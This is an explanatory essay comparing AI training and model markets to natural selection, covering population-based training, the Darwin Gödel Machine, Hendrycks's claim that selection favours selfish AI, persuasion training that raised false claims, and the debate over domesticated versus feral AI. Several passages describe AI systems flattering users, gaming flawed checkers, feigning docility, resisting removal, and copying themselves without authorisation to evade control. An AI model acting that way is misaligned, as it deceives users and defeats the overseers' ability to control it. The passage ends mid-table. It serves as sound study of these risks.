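Some companies now train several specialist models and then merge them. Cohere's 2025 technical report on Command A, a language model for businesses, describes how the company fine-tuned six copies of one model on different subjects, including code, mathematics and safety, and merged their weights. The company then trained a second round of specialists with reinforcement learning, merged those, and continued to train the merged model.

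DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes an alternative to merging weights. The company trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, all from the same base model. It then used the specialists to produce training data for one final model, which learned to imitate their answers, a method called distillation. Finally, it trained that model with reinforcement learning on several of these areas together.

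Distillation doesn't require compatible weights, because the new model trains on text that the specialists generate. Even models with completely different designs can acquire much of each other's ability this way. Speciation therefore isolates models much less than it isolates animals, which can't acquire another species' genes by watching it.

In both companies' methods, training splits into several lineages, then recombines into one. The specialists don't compete for a place in the next generation, since each has its own subject and the developers decide in advance that all of them will contribute. Each specialist also trains as a single lineage until they are recombined. The training of Command A and DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore wasn't strictly single-lineage, but it added little of the competition found in natural populations. Many leading developers publish too little about their methods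 for outsiders to know how common this kind of training is.

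## Competition between models within one training run

When Cohere and DeepSeek combine their specialists, every specialist contributes to the final model. Other methods make the models in a training run compete, then overwrite the losers with copies of the winners. Whole lineages compete in these methods, because one chain of weights continues in several copies while another ends. Biologists have studied this kind of competition in microbes, where it can be wasteful.

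### Clonal interference

When useful mutations are common in the flask of bacteria, an improvement can disappear because the line carrying it dies out. Suppose one line has a mutation that makes it grow 2% faster and another has a mutation that makes it grow 3% faster. The 3% line wins, although a cell with both mutations might have grown 5% faster. Without gene exchange, such a cell could arise only if one of the mutations happened again in the other line.

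Biologists call this clonal interference. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* explains that it slows a population's adaptation. According to *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference*, it is in theory worse in large populations and at high mutation rates, because several beneficial mutations are then more likely to be spreading at the same time.

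*Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* followed individual mutations through three evolution experiments. Of the mutations common enough to detect, 63% later became rarer, and 36% had died out by the end. Most of the more common mutations shared a cell with at least one other, so a good mutation could disappear because the rest of its lineage's genome was worse than a rival's.

Exchanging genes reduces competition between beneficial mutations. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, gave *E. coli* a plasmid, a loop of DNA that can carry genes from one cell to another. Gene exchange sped up adaptation about three times as much at a high mutation rate, where beneficial mutations competed, as at a low one.

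### Adding lessons together

Training a single set of weights avoids clonal interference. If one answer in a batch contains a useful step in geometry and another a useful step in algebra, the training program computes a weight change for each and adds the two, so the same model learns both.

Adding updates together can also filter out mistakes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examined training on majority answers, which are sometimes wrong. Across five models, errors on different problems pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the updates that problems had in common added up. Errors that recur across many problems, such as a widely shared misconception, would not cancel.

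Lessons conflict when a change that helps with one task hurts another. Suppose a model has two weights, and lesson A raises the first weight by 1. The table combines lesson A with three possible versions of lesson B. A lesson's benefit is the inner product of its own change and the combined change, which is the sum of their weight-by-weight products.

| Lesson A | Lesson B | Combined change | Benefit to A | Benefit to B |
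| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |

In the first row, the lessons don't affect each other. In the second, they conflict mildly, and each loses part of its benefit. In the third, the step makes the model worse at task A. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes a remedy that removes from each lesson the part that works against the other. In the third row, the combined change would then be (0.2, 1.4), which helps both tasks. The paper found that training for chat conflicted with training for mathematics, much more severely in some parts of the network than in others.

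Conflict is also likely when two prompts look alike to the model but need different answers, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows with a small artificial example. But conflict doesn't seem to be the usual case in reinforcement learning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that lessons from different tasks are nearly independent in reinforcement learning, as in the table's first row, and interfere much less than when a model learns to imitate examples. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found little sign that conflict between right and wrong answers explains why models never learn to solve some problems.

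Clonal interference eliminates improvements that would have worked well together, only because they arose in different cells. In a single set of weights, improvements mostly interfere with each other only when they are incompatible.

### Population-based training

Developers have a practical reason to run several models anyway. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and good values are hard to guess and may change during a run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed letting models with different settings compete. In one version of their method, each model, or learner, goes through this cycle:

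1. The learner trains by ordinary gradient steps with its own settings.
2. The program regularly scores it on the measure that the developers care about, which can differ from the one that the gradient steps improve.
3. Once the learner has trained for long enough since its last change, the program ranks it against the others.
4. If it is in the bottom 20%, the program replaces its weights and settings with those of a random learner from the top 20%.
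5. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

A toy example in the paper has two learners with two weights each. All the weights start at 0.9, and the best value for each is zero. A learner's score is 1.2 minus the sum of its squared weights, but one learner's settings let it improve only the first weight, and the other's only the second. Trained separately, each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. When the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly varies its settings, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Copying accounts for most of the gain, because a learner can take over the other's progress on one weight and then improve the other weight.

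In larger experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training with an equal number of learners that had random settings and never copied one another. Population-based training raised average scores from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. Populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable and sometimes worse results, but 20 to 40 learners were enough for consistent gains.

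Copying also brings back clonal interference. A model in the bottom fifth may have learned something that no top model has, and the program erases it when it overwrites that model's weights. In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, every final model descended from the same initial one, though several other families had survived for a long time. This outcome is almost inevitable, because each copy has a single parent and a family that dies out cannot return.

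### Population-Based Post-Training

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement fine-tuning of language models. Their main test was Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper. Eight learners started from the same four-billion-weight Qwen model, and each trained for 66 hours on its own four processors. A learner's fitness was its accuracy on 229 validation puzzles kept out of training, each of which it answered twice. A separate set of 998 test puzzles had no influence on the run.

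Validation scores are noisy, so the program intervenes only when a learner is in the bottom quarter and clearly behind the best one. Suppose the best learner scores 78% and the standard deviation of the eight scores is 2 points:

| Score of a learner in the bottom quarter | What the program does |
| --- | --- |
| 77% | Nothing |
| 75.5% | Keeps its weights but changes its settings |
| 73% | Replaces its weights with a stronger learner's, mixes the two learners' settings, then changes them |

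With these figures, the program changes settings when the gap exceeds 1.6 points and replaces weights when it exceeds 3.9. It compares learners after equal running time, so a learner can't get ahead just by running longer. The replacement weights come from one of the current leaders or from an earlier version that scored at least as well as the current best. When the program changes settings, each one has a 20% chance of moving up or down by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The settings include the learning rate, the number of answers per puzzle and the mix of puzzles.

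Xu and colleagues compared this population with eight independent runs and with a version that copied learners but never changed their settings. They tried carefully tuned initial settings and plausible but poor ones, including a learning rate twice as high. The table gives test accuracy over the last fifth of training. "Best" and "worst" are the learners that ranked highest and lowest on the validation puzzles.

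| Initial settings | Method | Average | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned | Independent runs | 75.40% | 78.00% | 73.03% |
| Tuned | Copying only | 77.73% | 77.76% | 77.54% |
| Tuned | Copying and changes | 77.59% | 78.12% | 77.03% |
| Poor | Independent runs | 40.87% | 45.86% | 26.70% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.07% | 70.47% | 69.68% |
| Poor | Copying and changes | 76.40% | 76.74% | 75.79% |

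When training started from tuned settings, the population raised the average by about two points, mainly by removing weak learners. Someone who needed only one model could have run eight independent learners, kept the best and done almost as well.

The independent runs that started with poor settings improved at first and then collapsed. Copying prevented most of the damage even though all eight learners kept the same poor settings, probably because a failing learner could restart from one that had done better by chance or from an earlier version. When copying was combined with changes to the settings, the population finished within about a point of its result when it started with tuned settings.

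#### Other tasks

The population averaged higher than independent runs on all four of the study's task sets, and the gains were larger outside Enigmata. Nemotron mixes science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks, and AppWorld consists of everyday errands that a model completes by writing code to operate apps.

| Test | Independent average | Population average | Independent best | Population best |
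| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron | 49.28% | 60.57% | 56.81% | 62.03% |
| AppWorld, normal | 76.99% | 84.73% | 78.47% | 86.90% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.83% | 63.18% | 68.35% | 64.24% |

Xu and colleagues also trained eight learners independently, using the same varied initial settings as the population. On Nemotron, the eight averaged only 45.89% on the test, but the one with the best validation score reached 60.01%. A repeat of the full population experiment reached 60.06%, so for someone who wanted a single model, training independent learners and keeping the best one worked about as well. On AppWorld's normal test, that approach scored 72.77%, well below the population's 86.90%.

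#### Reusing the discovered settings

If the population's only contribution was to find good settings, developers could use those settings from the start and skip the competition. To test this on Nemotron, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of all eight learners into one set, taking the median of numerical settings and the majority choice for the rest. They then used this set to train eight new, independent learners, which did better than the original independent runs but worse than the population.

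This rules out the simplest explanation, that the population just found a better starting point. It doesn't show that inheriting weights was essential, because the new learners kept one fixed set of settings, while the learning rate in the Enigmata population rose early and later fell. A stronger test would give an independent learner the whole sequence of settings that led to the best model.

An experiment more informative about inheritance let learners change their settings during training but never copy one another. The Nemotron average was 52.19%, about eight points below the full method. A bad change is harder to recover from when a learner cannot copy a healthy one, so changing settings and copying probably depend on each other.

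### Which population dynamics return

Population-based training has variation, inheritance and replacement, so its learners form a population in the full sense. Most of each learner's improvement still comes from gradient steps, and selection determines only which partly trained weights continue.

Competition between the eight learners does not restore frequency-dependent selection, because each learner answers the validation puzzles alone and its score does not depend on the other seven. Its survival depends on its rank, but so did the survival of the light moths, whose fitness was three regardless of the number of dark moths. In AlphaStar's league, rewards depended on opponents but there was no replacement. PopuLoRA used both opponent-dependent rewards and replacement.

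A learner would gain by lowering its rivals' scores, as the bullying hen did, but it has no way to do so. This limits what we can learn from the method about the rivalry argument. If developers let the learners share files or work on tasks together, the same copying rule could start to favour sabotage.

The models tend to become more alike, since nothing in the method protects rare behaviour. When Xu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on Nemotron, the standard deviation of the learners' test scores was 0.6 points in the population and 3.4 in the independent runs. Similar scores don't prove similar behaviour, but recent copies of the same few models are likely to behave alike. The settings stayed more varied because the program kept changing them. RePPO pushes models apart without replacing any, so it favours variety but doesn't copy better models over weaker ones.

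### GENOME

Population-based training copies weights whole, so it can't combine what two learners know. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, added merging in a method called GENOME, which uses no gradient steps after the initial specialists have been trained. The population consists of ten adapters for a two-billion-weight Gemma model, built by blending specialists in ten different subjects. Over ten rounds, the program:

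1. Picks pairs of parents, favouring high scores, and averages their weights in proportion to those scores.
2. Adds a little random noise to some of the weights in some of the models.
3. Scores the models on 200 validation examples from the new task.
4. Keeps the best models and fills the remaining places at random, again favouring high scores.

If the parents score 40% and 60%, each weight in the child is 40% of the first parent's value plus 60% of the second's. Useful changes from rival lines can therefore end up in one model, as they did in Cooper's bacteria, though averaging also dilutes them.

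GENOME raised accuracy on school mathematics from 40.8% for the best specialist to 49.3%, and on a reading test that requires reasoning from 30.4% to 35.3%. Zhang, Ye and colleagues then removed parts of an extended version to see how much each contributed. In that version, the models also learn from the best and worst members, and the top three combine their answers. Selection mattered much more than recombination. Choosing survivors at random lowered scores by an average of 14.7%, compared with 4.7% for removing the noise and 3.7% for removing the merging.

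These experiments don't show that a population learns better than a single lineage. The closest comparison was one adapter trained on all ten subjects together. It did much worse than GENOME, but it wasn't trained on the 200 examples from the new task. A fairer comparison would have used ordinary gradient training on those examples.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Another way to limit the losses from competition is to keep the losing branches. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. The model's weights stay fixed while the program evolves. At each step, an agent uses a record of its failures to rewrite part of its program, and the system tests the result. Every new agent that can still edit code joins an archive, however low its score.

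The system chooses the next parent at random, with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27. The weaker agent is therefore more likely to become the next parent. This resembles an advantage for rare types, because a branch becomes less attractive as more agents descend directly from it.

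After 80 rounds, the best agent had gone from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Two alternatives did worse:

| How the system chose parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any agent in the archive, by the formula | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
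| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Always building on the latest agent produces a single lineage, but an unusually fragile one, because all later agents build on any harmful rewrite. Always building on the best agent is a fairer comparison, and it still favours the archive. On SWE-bench, two of the eventual winner's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and always extending the best agent would probably have meant abandoning them. Three repeats of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap on that benchmark.

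Agents in the archive compete for the chance to have descendants, but none can remove another. Their improvements also stay in separate branches. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) addresses this by giving each agent the records of a group of parents, so that a discovery in one branch can lead to changes in another. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, guides the search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, which is closer to biological fitness than a test score is.

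### Overfitting the selector

Training a population of models adds a second target. Gradient steps improve each model's training reward, while copying favours models that score well on validation, even if their scores come from lucky guesses or flaws in the checker.

Chance alone can cause a replacement. If a learner's true accuracy on Enigmata is 78% and its 458 validation answers are independent, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Among eight equally good learners, the top score would then be about 2.8 points too high on average and the bottom score about 2.8 points too low. This gap of about 5.5 points exceeds the roughly four points that trigger a replacement, so the program will sometimes overwrite a learner with one that is no better. Keeping old versions as possible parents adds to the problem, because a lucky score stays on record.

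A learner's luck in sampling answers doesn't pass to its copies, which have to answer again. But a learner may also suit those 229 puzzles better than puzzles in general, and its copies inherit that. Only the total score affects which weights survive, so the program can't teach the learners the validation answers, but repeated selection on the same puzzles can still build up a small bias.

The evidence suggests that this bias is modest so far. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues improved the standard quality score by 0.52 points on the validation text and 0.35 on the test text, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Xu and colleagues' average gains also appeared on test tasks not used for selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent.

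Validation scores were less useful for choosing between members of the same population. On AppWorld's challenge test, the learner with the population's highest validation score scored 64.24%, while the one with the lowest scored 67.15%. Once copying had made the learners similar, their scores on the 55 validation tasks no longer showed which was better.

Flaws in the checker are more dangerous because they affect every test that uses it. Before training, Xu and colleagues found that about half the boards in one family of sliding puzzles were accidentally unsolvable, so a model could earn about half the marks by always answering "no solution". They corrected the puzzles. Otherwise, a learner that discovered this trick could have scored higher in both training and validation, and the program might have copied it over learners that were trying to solve the boards. In independent runs, only the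 learners that found the trick themselves would have used it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn of a similar risk for self-modifying agents. If the benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, the problem could grow with each generation. Selection can also work in the developers' favour if the validation measure includes something the training reward leaves out. For example, if a population is trained to give short answers, a selector that also checks correctness could remove the members whose answers are short but wrong.

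## Competition between models outside training

A finished language model competes with models from other companies. Developers decide which models to keep improving and which to withdraw, and customers decide which ones to use. A model might also spread by copying itself, if it had the ability and the access. These processes can change how common each model is, even when each was trained as a single lineage.

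Different companies' models might compete as variants, although identical copies of one model can't. If released models form a population, the rivalry argument could apply to AI even though one set of weights can't displace another during training.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems in this way. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

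1. AI systems will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds will spread more than others because of their traits.
4. So natural selection will act on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature won't protect humans.
6. Competition will stop people from counteracting this.
7. So the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

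Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for sparing those cubs would die out, even though lions don't intend to spread their genes. The definition is broad enough to cover an AI that seizes power, an app that makes itself addictive and, in many cases, a program that takes over someone's job.

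For premise 1, Hendrycks expects many AI systems instead of a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users want different things. For premise 3, he lists traits that would help a system spread. These include being useful, merely seeming useful (for example, by telling users what they want to hear), and being hard to remove. If a company has two systems that do the same job and has built its daily operations around one, it will find the other easier to switch off.

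The rules a company gives its AI also affect how well it competes. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can, plus some illegal things. It will therefore sometimes earn more, as long as the fines are smaller than the profits from breaking the law.

Premise 5 needs more defence because cooperation is common in nature. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations for cooperation and argues that none would lead AI systems to cooperate with humans once the systems were far more capable than we are.

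| Source of altruism | How it works | Why Hendrycks thinks it won't protect humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocity | Others return the help, directly or because of the helper's reputation | Humans would have little to offer in return |
| Kin selection | Relatives carry the same genes | AI systems would share far more with one another than with us |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups outcompete other groups | Groups of AI systems would do better without human members |
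| Moral reasoning | Thinking about ethics widens concern for others | AI systems might reach a morality that is bad for humans, or not act on the one they hold |

Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection would almost never favor AI systems that help humans, because the relatedness between a human and an AI system would be close to zero.

In Premise 6, Hendrycks argues that companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI will outperform those that insist on human checks, so the cautious ones will have to follow or fall behind. He uses the same point to answer the objection that people, not nature, do the selecting. A company under competitive pressure picks the AI that keeps it in business, which may not be the one its managers would freely choose.

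He presents this as an alternative to theories in which unreliable training gives an AI the wrong goals. His argument would still apply if every developer could train exactly the model it wanted, because some developers would want ruthless ones.

### What one release inherits from another

Premise 2 is not obviously true, because a new model inherits an old one's weights only if the company continues training the old model rather than starting again from random weights. Hendrycks replies that resemblance is enough for selection, and that companies reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. New models can also learn by imitating old ones, as in distillation.

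He bases this on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes without mentioning genes or reproduction:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a model's value for some trait, w is the factor by which its use grows or shrinks, Δz is the difference in the trait between the model and its successor, and a bar marks an average. The covariance in the first term is positive when models with more of the trait spread faster. The second term covers any change in the trait between a model and its successor.

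Suppose models A and B have a million users each, and flatter them in 10% and 20% of conversations. A year later A still has a million users and B has 1.5 million. Meanwhile both companies have released successors:

| What the companies did | Flattery in A's successor | Flattery in B's successor | Average over all users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed nothing | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Both trained against flattery | 7% | 17% | 13% |
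| A's company partly imitated B | 15% | 20% | 18% |

The average started at 15%. Customers' choices raised it by one point, and the companies' changes between releases moved it another two or three points up or down. For moths, the second term is usually small because offspring closely resemble their parents and mutations don't consistently push a trait in one direction. For released models, it can easily be larger than the first because developers change their models on purpose.

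Companies also borrow from one another, which *The Selfish Machine* gives as a reason to doubt that market competition is properly Darwinian. In most animals, traits pass only from parents to offspring, so lineages stay separate. AI companies share methods so freely that lineages mix, and Boudry and Friederich argue that this weakens selection. Their argument seems right about lineages but less convincing about traits, because a trait that wins customers doesn't need a surviving lineage if every competitor can copy it. In the table's last row, imitation spread flattery faster than customers' choices did.

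Some theorists argue that natural selection doesn't require reproduction. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* are meant as a proof of concept that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce, as long as interactions with the environment change which variants remain. On this view, a model would take part in natural selection just by staying in service longer than its rivals. But longer service only preserves what a model already has, so further improvements have to come from something else.

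*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters among the things that can persist from one version of an AI agent to the next. An agent could rewrite its own instructions and pass them to a new copy while the underlying language model stayed the same. This can happen within a working day, whereas a new model usually takes months to produce.

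#### Few models and few generations

The population of competing models, if it is one, is also small. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) argues against Hendrycks that AI seems to have little or none of what natural selection usually works with, such as large populations, truly new variation, reproduction and a regular turnover of generations.

If customers choose among ten models once a year and every company then builds on the winner, each choice conveys at most about 3.3 bits of information. A decade of such choices conveys at most about 33 bits, equivalent to about four letters of text. That is enough to make an existing trait such as flattery more common, but far too little to build a survival instinct from nothing, which would have to come from training.

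Hendrycks expects this to change. He argues that if AI systems design their own successors, generations could pass in minutes, and millions could pass in a human lifetime. His argument about natural selection is therefore much stronger for that future than for companies that release a few models a year.

### Why success in a market depends on rivals

An automatic checker gives a correct maths answer the same mark whatever other models answer. But a company that buys one AI assistant usually doesn't buy another for the same job, so selling one model often means a lost sale for another. This competition alone doesn't make selection frequency-dependent. The light moths also became a smaller share of the population as the dark ones spread, though the light moths' own fitness never changed.

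Frequency dependence appears when customers want different things. Suppose 60 businesses want a cautious coding assistant and 40 want a fast one. Ten companies each sell one of the two, and those selling the same kind split its customers equally.

| Companies selling cautious assistants | Customers for each of them | Customers for each company selling fast ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 6.7 | 40 |
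| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 |

A company gains by switching to whichever kind of assistant is undersupplied, so the market settles at six of one kind and four of the other. Birds whose beaks suit neglected seeds have the same advantage. An assistant can become more or less successful without changing, even if a company trained it on a fixed reward.

Popularity can also make a model more attractive, for example if software makers build their tools for the most widely used model first. An early lead may then matter more than quality, as it did for answers whose reward grew with their own share.

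Persuasion works differently again. Suppose an exaggerated sales pitch wins 56% of choices against a plain one, and two pitches of the same kind win 50% each. If a fraction q of rival companies exaggerate, the average results are

exaggerated pitch: 56 − 6q
plain pitch: 50 − 6q

Exaggerating always gains a company six points, so every company has a reason to do it. Once they all do, each is back at 50% and customers are worse informed. In the hawk-dove game, the competing animals suffer the damage themselves, but here people outside the competition suffer much of it.

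### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They used three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about news events. Training went like this:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, compared the messages and chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all of them.
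3. The program trained the model to make the majority's choice more likely and discarded the other message.

In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of the two messages. El and Zou trained two models, Qwen and Llama, with eight billion weights each, on 1,024 products, candidates or events per task. They tested the models on 1,024 others and had GPT-4o look for false or harmful content. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

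The table shows the results for text feedback. The third column is the share of choices the trained model won against its original version.

| Task | Model | Choices won | False claims before | False claims after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
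| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Populist language in the campaign messages also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

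These effects are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's sales pitches. That is about three more pitches across the whole test, which could easily be chance. When GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, it found misrepresentation in 1.8% of them once and in 2.5% twice. The near-tripling of false claims in Qwen's social media posts is much better supported, but Llama's posts on the same task became more accurate.

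El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area, instead of by a biography. Populism and misleading sales pitches increased again. On average, false claims in the campaign messages didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. So the effect depends a good deal on the audience.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) people preferred the trained Llama model's version to the original's, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real ones. Dishonesty can't have been the main cause, because false claims appeared in under 3% of the trained model's pitches and had risen by only 0.3 percentage points. The false claims look more like a by-product of livelier writing. El and Zou acknowledge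 that real customers might punish such claims over time, because people can use outside knowledge that the simulated audience lacked.

In this experiment, two messages from the same model competed. Training updated a single set of weights, and no model replaced another. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about selection among released models, but it does show a faster way for market pressure to change a model. A company that uses its customers' choices as a training reward doesn't have to wait for the market to eliminate less persuasive models. Gradient descent makes its own model more persuasive and also reinforces whatever other traits tend to accompany persuasive writing.

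### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems in a market meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But they object that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to show that selection will happen, then predicts traits that are typical only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

Dog breeding also meets the minimal conditions, but breeders have often wanted meek and obedient dogs, and a dog that attacks people may be put down before it can breed. Competition among dogs to reproduce has therefore led to many docile breeds. Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral once it escapes that control.

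By this definition today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. That doesn't make them safe, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But the danger then comes from what the breeders want, and selection itself doesn't imply a general tendency towards selfishness.

Hendrycks would answer that companies can't choose freely in a competitive market. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely yet flying has become much safer, partly through regulation and partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines. They make a similar case for nuclear power. They admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand from the inside. But breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history, and although some of their experiments went wrong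 and produced poisonous potatoes, they didn't make the plants selfish.

The aviation example is weaker than it looks because plane crashes are public and easy to recognise, which lets customers select for safety. A model that flatters its users or hides its mistakes may please them, so they can end up selecting against safety.

The breeder who wanted only eggs ended up with bullies even though he controlled his hens' reproduction. A selector also has to measure the right thing and avoid rewarding damage to rivals. An assistant that made it hard for users to move their records to a competitor would keep customers without being any more useful. This closely resembles Hendrycks's example of a system that is hard to remove.

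A clever AI might also pretend to be docile because it understands how people select AIs. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is an objection to a purely Darwinian account, but they leave open the possibility that training produced an unwanted goal in some other way and that selection then failed to remove it.

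### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026 by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

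Boudry replied in a long essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and Quillette published a version of it in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He then submitted a condensed version to PNAS, as he explains in *What Does AI Want?*, and the journal published it as "Domesticated, not feral".

The essay describes Tierra, an existing digital ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Although nobody sets a goal for them, they have evolved parasitism, deception and arms races. Tierra runs inside a closed environment, so it poses no danger, but it shows that blind selection can produce such behaviour in software.

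Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents have descendants. He seems right on this point, since no agent can reproduce except through a procedure the developers control.

#### Many breeders

The two sides also disagree about what happens when control is spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues argue that a company may select for docility while platforms that use its model select for engagement and criminals select for the ability to attack. They think this resembles ecology more than farming.

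Boudry answers that competition between models outside training still resembles the breeding of dogs and crops. Thousands of people bred them without a central plan, and the breeds developed in different directions because those people wanted different things. He argues that AI systems are similarly less likely to converge on one selfish type when there are many selectors.

That depends on what the selectors have in common. Dog owners wanted different sizes and coats, but nearly every company wants its AI to attract and keep customers. If a trait such as flattery helps with that in most markets, many companies could independently select for it. Boudry accepts that such selection may cause social harm, as it did with cigarettes, but he attributes the harm to people's pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution. This difference may matter less to someone worried about the outcome than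 it does for the theory.

#### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues see another problem with the comparison to farm animals. Farmers select cows for milk, which has little to do with whether they can control the cows, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans rely on their own greater cognitive ability to stay in control.

Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have been far stronger than any human for decades and are no harder to control than before. They show that a system can be very capable in one area without wanting to dominate. They are less reassuring about general ability, since a chess program can't write code, persuade anyone or understand that it is a program.

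#### What a breeder cannot see

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), published in July in answer to the letter, focuses on the limits of testing. It argues that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour, and that this can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model fails disastrously in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a failure. If the model then handles 100 million conversations a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day. Developers who compared this model with a safe one on this test would almost certainly see no difference in safety, and would choose between them on other grounds.

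This is a strong objection to the idea that breeding makes AI safe, but it supports Hendrycks less than it might seem, because a failure that doesn't show up in tests also gives a model no advantage in them. Selection would neither remove nor favour such a failure, which would spread only by chance or alongside a trait that people wanted. Selection can build up selfishness only if selfish behaviour helps models succeed and escapes notice, generation after generation.

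Boudry doubts that this is happening. He argues that models that appear to deceive people are mostly continuing the kind of story they have been placed in, and that companies respond by training later models not to do it. He cites improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working. Those scores are reassuring only if the tests reveal the behaviour that matters, and his critics dispute that they do.

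#### If some systems escape control

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing freely would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues say that current systems have shown some ability to copy themselves without authorisation, which they think could lead to an ecosystem scenario. They warn in their original paper that imperfect attempts at control would favour the systems best able to evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

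Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running on the internet, and one in a thousand has a change that helps it hide. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones:

| Sweeps | Ordinary copies left | Hidden copies left | Hidden share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
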